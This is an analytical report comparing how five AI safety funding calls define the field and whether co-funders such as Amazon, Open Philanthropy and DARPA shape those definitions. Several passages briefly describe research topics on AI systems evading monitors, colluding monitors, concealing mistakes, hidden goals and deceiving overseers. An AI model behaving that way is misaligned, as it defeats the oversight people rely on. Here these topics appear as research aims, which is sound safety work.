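Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much AI safety should include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a very broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, against two narrower ones. The last column of this table lists the calls that come closest to each definition.

| Conception | What counts as AI safety | Closest calls |
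|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | All five, for the most part |
| Catastrophic | Research on catastrophic harm from future systems | The Alignment Project |
| Engineering | Research that uses the methods of safety engineering | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by its usefulness. They think a good one should explain what existing safety research has in common and help to reduce harm.

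Their case for the first purpose is that small and catastrophic harms often have the same causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained both. This is a good reason for researchers to read each other's work, but problems with the same cause may need different remedies. For example, a developer could delete bomb-making instructions from the training data, but deleting all the hate speech might leave the model unable to recognize it and therefore useless to a moderator.

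For the second purpose, they argue that any narrower definition rules out some projects before anyone has compared their merits. One objection is that a field covering every harm would lose its priorities and neglect catastrophes. They reply that if work on catastrophes prevents the most harm, ranking projects by harm prevented will put it first anyway.

The reply assumes that reviewers can make the comparison. Suppose one project would prevent about 50 deaths from misread scans, and another would slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. The second project would prevent 1,000 deaths on average if it reduced that chance by one in a million, but only 0.1 if it reduced it by one in ten billion. Nobody can measure such small changes, so the ranking would depend on a guess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is much easier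 to assess, which could lead cautious reviewers to favour the scan project regardless of which project would prevent more deaths.

The worry about priorities is a good argument for narrow calls, but a weaker one for defining the field narrowly. Medicine covers both sprained ankles and pandemics, and governments still set money aside for pandemics. Similarly, a funder can reserve money for catastrophic risks without denying that research on bias is safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to be open to work that isn't framed around catastrophe. This is reasonable advice for a funder's whole portfolio, but it would be too restrictive as a rule for every call, because funders could then not reserve any call for catastrophic risks.

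Even their definition excludes questions about power and legitimacy, and work whose main purpose is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. A project to help borrowers challenge a loan refusal might qualify for NSF's responsible technology programme but fall outside the broadest of these definitions of AI safety.

### The case for narrower terms

History supports the narrower meaning. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes AI safety as a community that formed around the fear that AI could endanger people and society as a whole. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), an early survey, used the more specific name "AGI safety", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's. A separate name makes the subject clear without reserving the term "AI safety" for it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini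 would still object, because they oppose a separate discipline for catastrophic risks under any name.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, and leaves deliberate attacks to security. The distinction is useful when chance failures and attacks need different tests, as they do for automatic braking in cars. It works less well for AI control, because a coding agent that tries to get past its monitor is an adversary even though nobody intended the harm.

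A funder could also keep the field broad and define the risk more precisely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that writers often use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of human extinction. Applicants who disagree about what AI safety is would still understand a call for research on human extinction.

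### What a count of papers can show

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) support a broad definition of AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023. They searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. After screening 2,783 papers, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour and included the papers on existential risk.

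The search probably favoured this result. "Robust" is a standard word in papers about noisy data, whereas much alignment research appears on forums and in preprints, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge they mostly left out. But they also removed papers that gave no clear safety motive, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the size of the group. Their review shows that many researchers who care about safety work on ordinary failures.

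A count of papers doesn't show what funders should prioritize. A topic may have few papers because it is unimportant or because nobody has funded it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that a focus on existential risk could exclude researchers, mislead the public and turn people who doubt such risks against safety measures. These effects are plausible, but counting papers can't show whether they occur.

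### Shared methods and conflicting aims

The example of the insurer's model suggests that the calls have much in common. A method that revealed the model's reliance on region would help a fairness researcher protect honest claimants, a robustness researcher predict where the model would fail, and an alignment researcher check what it had learned to pursue.

Other results would not transfer. A proof that a weak judge can referee a debate wouldn't help a lender decide which fairness criterion to give up, and statistics on loan refusals wouldn't help anyone detect whether a coding agent plants backdoors. The aims can even conflict. For example, a military system that obeys its operator more reliably can be more dangerous to bystanders.

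The calls are best understood as covering several problems within one broad field. The problems share some methods, but progress on one may not help with another, so funders can't assume that success under one definition makes AI safer under the others.

### What funders gain and lose from a vague term

A vague label can still be useful. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) examines labels that link many kinds of research to a public concern. Such a term helps scientists raise money and gives them room to pursue their own interests. Later, funders can also use it to press scientists for useful results.

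In the 1990s, many scientists working in nanotechnology were content to call their work materials science or chemistry. In 2000, the US government announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative, which brought together agencies that seldom collaborated. Other countries rushed to match it, and research centres added "nanotechnology" to their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

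The funding also led to a dispute over who belonged in the field. Eric Drexler had popularized the term "nanotechnology" with his vision of building things molecule by molecule, but mainstream researchers dismissed this as science fiction and kept the label for themselves. By the late 2000s, policy makers wanted practical returns. A Dutch programme that had funded basic research with some possible applications was replaced by one that had to relate much of its work to energy, water, health and food.

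Funders of AI safety have similar reasons to choose a broad term. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names backers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. When the McGovern Foundation supported NSF's responsible technology programme, its president spoke of equity and justice. Partners with such different concerns could probably agree on "AI safety" more easily than on a list of failures to prevent.

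The forum, an industry body, took over the fund after the original manager announced its own closure in June 2025. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. This narrowing resembles the later stage of nanotechnology, although a new manager with limited money might have narrowed the scope anyway.

Applicants may write proposals that fit a call's title but not its scope, and funders risk paying for old research under a new name. *Untangling the Web of E-Research* (2009) compared the descriptions of 341 NSF projects with a separate sample of publications on internet-based research. "Collaborative" was the fourth most common term in the project descriptions but was fairly rare in the publications. Because the samples were different, this doesn't prove anyone misled NSF, but it suggests that researchers adopt a funder's vocabulary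 when they apply for funding.

A funder can limit these problems by combining a broad title with precise exclusions, as Schmidt Sciences did in its trustworthy AI call. This is harder in a joint call because the partners have to agree on what to exclude. A vague term may have appealed to them because it avoided that argument.

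## Which research does each definition admit or exclude?

The table below compares seven imaginary proposals with all five calls. "In" means that the project fits the call unchanged. "Recast" means that the team could keep its main question but would have to change its leader, the system it studies, its purpose or its evidence. The verdicts are interpretations of the published rules, and a question mark shows where a programme officer could easily disagree. The AI Forge verdicts are based on the 15 challenges in DARPA's first report.

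| Proposal | Fairness in AI (2021) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | AI Forge | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hiring model equal error rates for men and women | In | Recast? | Out | Out | Out |
| Prove a limit on how often a drone with a learned controller collides | Out | In | Recast? | Recast | Out |
| Defend an image classifier against attackers | Out | Out | Recast | In | Out |
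| Find out whether a weak judge can check a stronger system | Out | Recast | In | Recast | Recast |
| Search inside a language model for unintended goals | Recast? | Recast? | In | In | Out |
| Detect collusion among trading agents with different owners | Out | Recast? | Recast | Recast? | In |
| Study a welfare-eligibility system in the field, led by a sociologist | Recast | Out | Out | Out | Out |

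More than a third of the verdicts are "Recast", so how an applicant describes a project can matter as much as its subject. No real team could have chosen among all these calls, because they opened over several years.

The funders excluded research in different ways. In the fairness call, NSF required fairness to be the clear motive for every project, which rules out the drone, classifier, weak-judge and collusion projects. The multi-agent funders wrote ten exclusions, which the Cooperative AI Foundation lists on a separate page, *Out-of-Scope Topics*. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance for applicants has no such list. Its two questions about collective security are the main test of what qualifies, and the hiring project addresses neither. None of DARPA's 15 challenges concerns fairness.

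### Defence against attackers

Of two programmes in which NSF was a partner, one would exclude the classifier team's research and the other would admit it. In 2023, NSF refused research on securing systems against adversaries. DARPA devoted a third of its AI Forge challenges to such research.

With AI Forge, DARPA wants to move beyond "static, model-centric defenses", because attackers can now probe a system repeatedly and learn from the results. For example, a team might train a classifier to recognize stop signs even when someone has put stickers on them. If each new sticker design has an independent 0.5% chance of fooling the classifier, an attacker who tries 1,000 designs has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. DARPA expects AI attackers to make thousands of attempts a second. The sticker project is still in scope, but it would be a stronger candidate if the defence could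 detect repeated attempts and respond.

The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that work on vision models could qualify if it was relevant to AI safety, and that work on software security could qualify under a similar condition. The classifier team might meet both conditions by showing that a misaligned system could use the same technique, perhaps by altering an image to get past an AI monitor.

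In the multi-agent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners asked for research on attacks that spread between agents. If a malicious web page hijacks a shopping agent, research on protecting that agent is out of scope. If the hijacked agent then passes false instructions to agents with other owners, a study of how the attack spreads is in scope.

### Who needs to understand the model

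Every call admits some form of interpretability research, but the funders had different users in mind. In the fairness programme, NSF wanted explanations that would help people interpret a system's results and find the causes of unfairness. The team looking for hidden goals would therefore have to narrow its search, perhaps to whether a hiring model has learned to prefer men, and a programme officer might reasonably consider that a different project.

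DARPA's users are operators who have to predict, explain and audit what a system does. DARPA also wants proof of what causes a system's behavior, because many current methods show only correlations. Suppose researchers find an internal feature that activates whenever an agent conceals a mistake. The feature might cause the concealment, or it might only register that a mistake has occurred. To find out, the researchers could suppress the feature and see whether the agent starts reporting its mistakes.

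The Alignment Project is more concerned with models that may deceive the people overseeing them. UK AISI's *Interpretability* asks whether lie detectors that work on weak models also work on stronger ones, and whether they become less effective when developers train models against them. Another problem is distinguishing intent to deceive from mere falsehood. A model writing a detective story produces many false sentences without lying to anyone, so a detector that reacted to falsehood would raise constant false alarms.

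The same finding could therefore interest both funders, but the team would have to argue for it differently. DARPA's reviewers would want to know whether an operator could act on it during a mission. UK AISI's reviewers would want reason to believe that the method will still work on future models, including those that do much of their reasoning without putting it into words.

The multi-agent funders excluded research on interpreting individual agents, but they wanted tools that help human overseers understand whole populations of agents. They also wanted research on "goals" that a group has but its members lack. The hidden-goals team couldn't easily switch to these topics. Its method is to examine the internal workings of one model, but a group's goals appear in how its members interact, and owners might not let outsiders inspect their agents.

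### What a required guarantee keeps out

NSF's 2023 call mentioned unintended objectives, but the hidden-goals team would have had trouble with the required sections. A team exploring a model doesn't yet know what it will find, so it would struggle to define safety for the whole system or say how to measure it.

The team could recast the project by training 100 small models with known hidden goals and counting how many of the goals its method finds. By the rule of three, finding all 100 would support a claim that the method misses fewer than about 3% of such goals. But planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, which are what the team set out to study. A sympathetic programme officer might have accepted the original project as a step towards a measurable guarantee.

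Even the drone team, whose project is clearly in scope, would have to do more than prove something about its controller. Say it proves that the drone collides on at most 1 in 100,000 flights, provided that its position sensor is accurate to within 10 cm. If the sensor is less accurate than that on 1 in 1,000 flights, the guarantee for the whole drone is much weaker:

Chance of a collision ≤ 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101

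This is about 1 in 990, and almost all of it comes from the sensor. The team would have learned that a better sensor could improve the guarantee far more than a better proof. The team would also have to check the result in simulation and on a real drone, though a small-scale drone would do.

The hiring team might recast equal error rates as a safety requirement, since NSF let applicants propose their own notion of safety and named criminal justice and finance among its application areas. The team could promise that the gap in error rates between men and women would stay below two percentage points when the employer began recruiting in new places. If the model wrongly rejects about 20% of qualified candidates, measuring the gap to within two points at 95% confidence would require data on about 3,100 qualified men and as many qualified women. The team would also have to find out which rejected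 candidates were qualified, something employers rarely learn. A programme officer might still reply that the project belongs in a fairness programme.

The drone team could also apply to other funders, but a collision bound alone would probably not satisfy them. For AI Forge, the team would have to show that the bound predicts performance in the field and supports an assurance case. For the Alignment Project, it might extend the proof to agents that exploit flaws in their rewards. Whether this would qualify is doubtful, because an ordinary collision is a failure of competence and the project funds protection against misaligned systems.

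The two international calls were more open to exploratory research. The UK AI Security Institute accepted papers, code, simulations and experiments as final products, and had no preference between projects with immediate effects and those that might be useful later. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners reserved a funding tier of up to $300,000 for exploratory projects, pilot studies and focused technical investigations.

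### The same question about different systems

The weak-judge project is in scope for the Alignment Project as either theory or experiment. UK AISI asked theorists when weaker systems or people can supervise more capable ones, and it also invited experiments on debate and similar methods.

DARPA included scalable oversight in AI Forge too, but under the heading of AI systems that make scientific discoveries. It wanted automated judges of scientific work and ways to test whether those judges are reliable. A team that had planned debates about legal contracts could instead run debates about the design of a chemistry experiment, with students as the weak judges and a laboratory test to determine which side was right.

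NSF's 2023 call accepted "interactive" techniques for establishing safety, which would include debate. But applicants had to validate their methods on an actual system, so a theorem about debates wouldn't be enough. Applicants could, for instance, test whether debates expose dangerous advice from an AI medical assistant.

In the multi-agent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners excluded solutions that depend on one party controlling every agent. Ordinary debate conflicts with this rule because one developer controls both debaters. The funders also wanted to extend scalable oversight to groups of agents, so researchers could study whether a weak judge can supervise agents whose owners have competing interests.

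The collusion project fits the multi-agent call best. Detecting hidden coordination was one of the funders' topics, although the team would need a more realistic market than two petrol stations. The team could easily explain why the market won't pay for the research, since the agents' owners profit from high prices and each customer loses too little to fund an investigation.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* also covers collusion, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to monitor one another. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions will get past all three. If the monitors collude with the agent they are watching, they could let every harmful action through. The trading team would have to show that its method can detect this kind of collusion as well.

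AI agents may also be able to collude in ways that people can't. For example, an agent that promises to match a rival's price could show the rival part of its code as evidence that it isn't bluffing. UK AISI wants to know how much agents should be able to see of one another to encourage cooperation without making collusion easier.

The trading team treats cooperation among agents as the threat, but one of DARPA's challenges is to keep a group of agents cooperating after an enemy has taken over some of them. To fit this challenge, the team could look for captured agents that secretly coordinate against the others, but a programme officer might see little of the original project in this. Under NSF's 2023 call, the team could treat the whole market as one system and set a limit on how far prices may rise above costs. It would then have to validate its method on a real or small-scale market.

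### Country, employer and budget

Rules about applicants can exclude a project even if its subject is acceptable. The next table compares the main rules. The AI Forge column gives the rules that GovSignals published for the first cycle.

| | Fairness in AI (2021) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | AI Forge | Multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead organization's country | United States | United States | Any | United States | Any |
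| Can a company lead? | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Project budget | $600,000 to $1 million | Up to $1.5 million | £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more | Up to $1.5 million | Up to $1 million |
| Project length | Up to 3 years | Up to 3 or 4 years, depending on size | Usually 6 to 24 months | 12 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Work on real systems | Applicants must plan to develop, test or use the research in them | Required, though small-scale systems are allowed | No general requirement | Teams must demonstrate their results | Advanced agents in realistic conditions |

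Limits on country and subject together exclude more research than either does alone. A Canadian team with the hiring project has no call to apply to, because NSF's calls were open only to American institutions and the two international calls don't cover the subject. Outside the United States, only the weak-judge, hidden-goals and collusion projects are in scope without changes. Researchers abroad evidently wanted this kind of funding, since UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the Alignment Project's first round.

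Only the Alignment Project allowed a company to lead a grant. A drone manufacturer, for example, could not have applied to NSF in its own name, even if it had a promising safety proof and a fleet to test it on. Independent researchers could apply to either international call, but would normally need an organization to manage the money.

AI Forge has the strictest rules on which institutions can take part. According to GovSignals, it excluded national laboratories and federally funded research centres, even as partners, although some of them specialize in national security. The multi-agent funders, by contrast, invited national laboratories to apply. Each university could submit only one AI Forge proposal per cycle, so a university with strong teams in both interpretability and robustness had to choose which team's proposal to submit.

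NSF also restricted participation by its partners' staff. Amazon employees and consultants could join a fairness project only if they had a main job elsewhere and took part only in that role. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not join a 2023 project, even as unpaid collaborators.

### Research that falls between the calls

The welfare study is the only one of the seven proposals that no call admits as it stands. In this hypothetical example, the sociologist plans to spend a year in a benefits office, watching caseworkers use the software and interviewing people whose claims it refused.

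The fairness call comes closest to admitting a sociologist's fieldwork study. NSF named sociology among the relevant disciplines and wanted to know how different groups judge whether a system is trustworthy. But it was the only one of the five calls with a formal rule about the leader's discipline, and a sociologist without computer science expertise would not have qualified to lead a project. The study would also lack the required computational innovation, and the $600,000 minimum budget is far more than one person's fieldwork is likely to cost.

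The sociologist could instead join a computer scientist's team that is building software to detect unfair refusals. This would satisfy NSF, but the fieldwork would serve the software, and the team might overlook problems that the software can't record. Suppose that 1,000 people are eligible for a benefit, and 200 of them give up on the online form. The system wrongly refuses 40 of the 800 who finish it. Its error rate is 5%, but 24% of eligible people (240 of 1,000) don't get the benefit. A researcher who had only the system's decisions wouldn't know about the 200 who gave up, but one who interviewed people in the waiting room would have a good chance of finding out why they did.

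The study would fit the other funders' calls less well. The UK AI Security Institute accepted non-technical research that matched its priorities, but it was interested in the errors of people who supervise AI. The sociologist could study how caseworkers overlook the software's mistakes, but would have to drop the claimants from the project. NSF's 2023 call required a technique for establishing safety, and the multi-agent funders excluded both non-technical work and work on the safety of single systems. DARPA's challenges concern national security.

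Some harms would fall outside all five definitions even if a computer scientist led the research. Suppose the welfare software refuses anyone whose form arrives a day late, so people who need the money lose it. The rule affects every group equally, and the software applies it reliably and does exactly what the agency intends. No attacker has interfered with the software, and it doesn't interact with other agents.

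NSF's calls left some room for research on such a case. The fairness topics included ethical decision-making systems, and applicants in 2023 could have proposed a safety requirement that the software not refuse eligible people. A programme officer might have accepted a technical project on either basis. But neither call clearly invited the more obvious study of whether the agency should have such a rule and whether software should enforce it.

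None of the calls plainly invites research on unequal access to AI either. A landlord's AI agent might negotiate better than the cheaper agents that tenants can afford, and so raise rents throughout the building. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners excluded such inequality, treating it as a separate research agenda. The agent does what the landlord wants, so it isn't misaligned in the Alignment Project's sense. NSF wanted the benefits of AI to reach all parts of society, and a team studying fairness might have used this aim to justify a project on bargaining software. But NSF's technical examples mostly concern bias within a system, whereas the tenants' disadvantage comes from what they can afford.

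These gaps are in five calls, not in all research funding. The sociologist, for example, would have had a much better chance in NSF's responsible technology programme, which did not expect project leaders to be computer scientists.

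## Does the definition follow the co-funder?

NSF's calls allow a rough test, because the agency stays the same while its partner changes.

### One agency with three partners

Each partner had its own reason to join. Prem Natarajan, a vice-president in Amazon's Alexa division, said in *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* that the company needed fair machine-learning systems to keep its customers' trust. Open Philanthropy was worried about advanced AI, and DARPA works on national security.

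| NSF's partner | What the partner wanted | What the joint call covered |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2019 to 2021 | Products that customers trust | Unjustified differences in how AI treats people |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, 2023 | Less risk from advanced AI | Strong evidence that systems with trained components are safe |
| DARPA, 2026 | AI for national security | AI that operators can understand, control and defend |

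In every row, the call's subject suits the co-funder. NSF's 2024 responsible technology programme also fits the pattern. Only a year after its assurance call, NSF returned to values such as fairness, with philanthropies whose leaders spoke of justice. A change of partner would explain that return, unlike a steady drift from fairness towards security.

Three matches are still weak evidence. There are six ways to pair three partners with three subjects, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

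The NSF divisions and staff behind the calls also changed. NSF's Division of Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences helped to run the 2019 fairness call but had no part in the 2023 call. Two divisions responsible for computing foundations and computer networks had joined by then, and none of the programme officers named in 2019 appears in the 2023 document. Specialists in software verification may have preferred assurance regardless of who co-funded the call.

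NSF ran the competitions with Amazon and Open Philanthropy, whereas DARPA published the research challenges for AI Forge. The three main headings in those challenges follow the White House's AI Action Plan, quoted in DARPA (2026), which had already asked for a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The closest match in the table may therefore reflect the White House's priorities more than either agency's.

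### The same funder behind different definitions

Amazon's funding is evidence against the idea that each funder has its own definition of AI safety. In 2019, Amazon paid for research on fairness. In 2025, its cloud business supported the Alignment Project, whose scope would exclude a study of bias in hiring software.

This counterexample is limited because Amazon's role differed between the two programmes. Amazon was NSF's only partner in the fairness programme, which its Alexa division announced. Amazon Web Services was one of nine organizations behind the Alignment Project at its launch, and it contributed computing power. Almost any technical programme can use computing power, so the company didn't need a view about alignment to offer it.

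Open Philanthropy is a better test because it ran its own call shortly before it joined NSF's. In that call, which closed in January 2022, it asked for research on how to get systems "more capable than their designers" to try to do what their designers intended.

| | Open Philanthropy alone | Open Philanthropy with NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent | Highly capable AI pursues power in unintended ways, and people lose most of their influence over the future | A system with trained components behaves unsafely in conditions nobody tested |
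| Research wanted | Forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, truthful and honest AI | Designing systems to meet a stated safety requirement, and checking that they do |
| What applicants had to explain | How the result would make a loss of human influence less likely | When the system would be safe, and how to measure its safety |
| Who could apply | Anyone | American universities and non-profits |

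If Open Philanthropy had dictated the 2023 call, it would probably have looked more like Open Philanthropy's own 2021 call. Deception is a central worry in that call, but NSF's programme description doesn't mention it. A project on training models not to deceive their judges would have suited Open Philanthropy well, but applicants would have had to rewrite it as a measurable safety requirement for NSF.

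Open Philanthropy had already paid for alignment research directly, so it may have been content for NSF to reach different researchers with a different definition. According to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), the projects from Open Philanthropy's own call received $16.6 million, more than three times what it gave NSF.

Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also backed calls with very different scopes. Both supported the Alignment Project and then, within a year, a multi-agent call that excluded research on the alignment of single agents. The two calls were compatible, since each covered what the other left out.

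OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project after the UK AI Security Institute had published its research agenda. OpenAI's £5.6 million therefore can't have bought the agenda's wording, though it may have affected how much research the project could support.

### Three papers behind the multi-agent call

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners in the multi-agent call named three papers as their inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself.

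In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AI with general abilities might first appear as a network of specialized agents, none of which has such abilities alone. For example, one agent might be good at finding information, another at writing software and a third at managing money. Safety tests on each agent separately could miss what the three can do together.

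| Paper | Main idea | Related research in the call |
|---|---|---|
| *Distributional AGI Safety* (Google DeepMind) | Agents should trade in controlled "sandbox" economies with audits, reputations and oversight | Sandboxes, reputation systems, oversight of groups |
| *Scaling Trust* (ARIA) | Agents need secure ways to make contracts without an intermediary | Binding commitments that need no outside enforcer |
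| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation) | Groups of agents can collude, come into conflict, become unstable or act as one agent | Detecting collusion, stabilizing networks, defining collective goals |

The partners also adapted these ideas. Tomašev and colleagues propose the sandbox as a safeguard, a closed-off market where agents do business under supervision. In the call, a sandbox is mainly a laboratory where researchers can watch dangerous group behaviour without releasing the agents. A team that designed a safe market for working agents would follow the paper closely, but the funders would also want to know what other researchers could measure in it.

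This is the clearest evidence in any of the five calls that co-funders shaped the definition, but it doesn't show who drafted which passage. A committee might also have listed one paper from each of the three partners out of tact. The funders also cite work going back to 1986, so the partners didn't invent the subject.

Schmidt Sciences manages the call but wrote none of the three papers, although it counts the call towards its own programmes.

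### How the 2023 call got its wording

The history of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is harder to reconstruct. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, announced the call on the forum LessWrong in February 2023, in a post titled *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*. He wrote that the call followed "a year of negotiation" and that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential to creating it. He didn't say who negotiated or what they disagreed about.

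If the year is accurate, the talks began around the time Open Philanthropy's own call closed. Open Philanthropy's $5 million was a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to spend, so "essential" probably doesn't mean it paid for most of the research. Its offer may have persuaded NSF to open a separate programme, or to open one sooner.

Hendrycks had also published a plan for the field with Carlini and other colleagues. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) divided research on safe machine learning into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. Several passages in NSF's call closely resemble the paper.

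| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | NSF, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Systems "are rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities" | Systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" |
| Developers test systems "pointwise using specific cases" | Developers evaluate systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" |
| Models are often overconfident, and the hardest cases are those unlike the training data | Systems may report "unjustified confidence levels out-of-distribution" |
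| Researchers should look for "unexpected model functionality" | Researchers may need to look inside models for "unexpected behavior" |
| Agents can make "competent errors", such as booking a flight to the wrong city | Systems can fail by "competently achieving unintended objectives" |

Most of these ideas were common among safety researchers, and Open Philanthropy had used the related term "competent misgeneralization" in its own call. The similarities in the first two rows are less likely to be a coincidence. The opening sentences make the same three points in the same order, ending with high-stakes settings, and "pointwise" is an unusual word for this complaint. Whoever drafted NSF's introduction had almost certainly read the paper or something based on it.

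But the call also departs from the paper in ways Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't have chosen. They treat attackers and rare events as two halves of robustness, and suggest that researchers might find a way to deal with both together. NSF kept rare events but excluded attackers, and it didn't mention alignment by name.

Much of what NSF required in the four compulsory sections isn't central to the paper either. The mathematical methods NSF suggested include program analysis, synthesis and verification, which computer scientists use to show that software meets a specification.

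In *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the workshop for the programme's investigators, researchers from that tradition instead say the catalyst was the need for safe autonomous systems in control and robotics. Both accounts can be true, because NSF could have had robots in mind while it negotiated with a philanthropy that was worried about something else. Neither account is neutral, since Hendrycks was thanking a funder and many of the workshop's participants had grants from the programme.

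The paper's influence is therefore easiest to see in the opening paragraphs, which constrain applicants least. Verification research had more influence on the required sections.

One exclusion may be an exception. In June 2022, during the year of negotiation, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety research can speed up AI progress as a side effect. They wanted researchers to improve safety by more than general progress would have anyway. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks leads, similarly rules out, in *CAIS AI Safety Research*, research that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities.

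NSF's refusal to fund safety improvements that come mainly from better scores on standard tasks is similar to this rule but narrower. It could equally be what remained of a broader proposal after negotiation or NSF's own precaution against paying for ordinary machine learning under a new name.

Even a proven link to these papers wouldn't show that Open Philanthropy wrote the definition, because neither paper was its own. Open Philanthropy's staff could have passed on the ideas, Hendrycks could have advised NSF, or a programme officer could have read the literature.

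### Writing the rules and choosing the projects

Published rules say much more about how partners take part in selection than about how they take part in drafting.

| Call | During selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (2019) | Amazon could not see proposals or observe the review, and received only summary figures | Amazon paid its share under its own agreements, could require reports and site visits, and received a free licence to inventions |
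| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and see proposals and anonymous reviews, but NSF made the decisions | Both received information from project reports |
| Alignment Project | Each funder could score applications by its own criteria | Companies could face extra terms set by the funders |
| Multi-agent call | The funders consider applications together | Whoever pays for a project may add its own conditions or guidance |

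NSF restricted Amazon's role in selecting proposals more than Open Philanthropy's. One likely reason is that Amazon sells the kind of product the researchers were studying. A company that could read the proposals might learn before anyone else about a bias test that was promising or damaging to its business.

Keeping a partner away from reviewers doesn't limit its influence on the call's text. Suppose 200 teams have an idea for a call, the scope rules out 150, and reviewers choose 10 of the other 50. A partner that helped write the scope would have helped turn away 150 teams without reading any proposals, while a partner with one vote in five on the review panel could change the result only for a few projects near the cut-off.

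The Alignment Project's partners could leave its agenda unchanged and still favour the parts they like. If most of them preferred experiments, for example, mathematicians might win few grants even though the UK AI Security Institute had invited them to apply.

Amazon also stayed in contact with the researchers it paid. Each project had to budget for two meetings a year, one in Washington, D.C., and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Amazon's researchers could advise a project if the grant holder asked or agreed, but NSF said they would not try to direct the work. A researcher who hoped for more money from Amazon might follow their advice anyway.

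### The dispute over Amazon's part

In May 2019, as researchers were preparing their first submissions to the fairness programme, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler criticised it in *Nature*. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, he argues that companies have gained too much power to frame research on how their own systems affect society.

Benkler acknowledged that Amazon would have no say in the review, but complained that NSF had lent the company the legitimacy of its process for very little money. He calculated that the programme's $7.6 million was about 0.03% of what Amazon had spent on research and development in 2018. He thought that NSF had, in exchange, weakened public research as a counterweight to industry-funded research. He added that Amazon could still use contractual, technical and organizational means to promote projects that suited it.

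He didn't want to shut companies out altogether, because they have data and expertise that researchers need. He wanted governments to make them share the data with independent, publicly funded researchers, and to spend more public money on independent research.

In an email that AIwire published, NSF replied that partnerships bring real problems to university researchers and help their results reach the market. It said that many other companies and agencies also considered fairness a priority. It repeated that Amazon would not choose the projects, and said the research was expected to produce open-source tools and public datasets. It added that Amazon's researchers would take part only if the grant holder agreed, and that Amazon did not want information that researchers weren't going to share widely.

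Amazon declined to comment on the programme to Wired, according to *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms*, which also reports criticism from other academics. Amazon's main public defence is therefore the launch announcement, in which Natarajan wrote that the company had to work closely with academic researchers to keep biases out of the systems it built.

NSF answered the charge of favouritism well. A company that can't see the proposals can't easily reject those from its critics, and open results are as useful to Amazon's competitors as to Amazon. But Benkler's main concern was who frames the questions, and NSF didn't say who had chosen fairness as the subject or drafted the list of topics.

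Suppose Amazon sells face recognition software to a police force. One research team wants to study how to make the software's error rates equal across groups, and another wants to study whether the police should use it at all. The call clearly invited proposals like the first team's. Reviewers could be completely independent of Amazon and still never see a proposal from the second team. This could happen without Amazon planning it, since NSF's own preference for computational research would have had much the same effect.

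The call also did little to provide the data Benkler wanted. It allowed Amazon to offer researchers software and computing but did not require the company to share its records with them. A team investigating bias in Amazon's products would have had to rely on what it could observe from outside or what the company chose to provide.

The criticism doesn't seem to have changed the arrangement. COSSA's *NSF Announces Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Amazon*, a notice to social scientists about the 2020 round, again describes Amazon as a partial funder with no role in selection.

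### Three explanations for the match

A co-funder may have written the definition, the partners may have chosen to work together because they already agreed, or the agency may have used a partner's money for something it already wanted to do. In all three cases, the table would show each partner's interests matching the call it co-funded.

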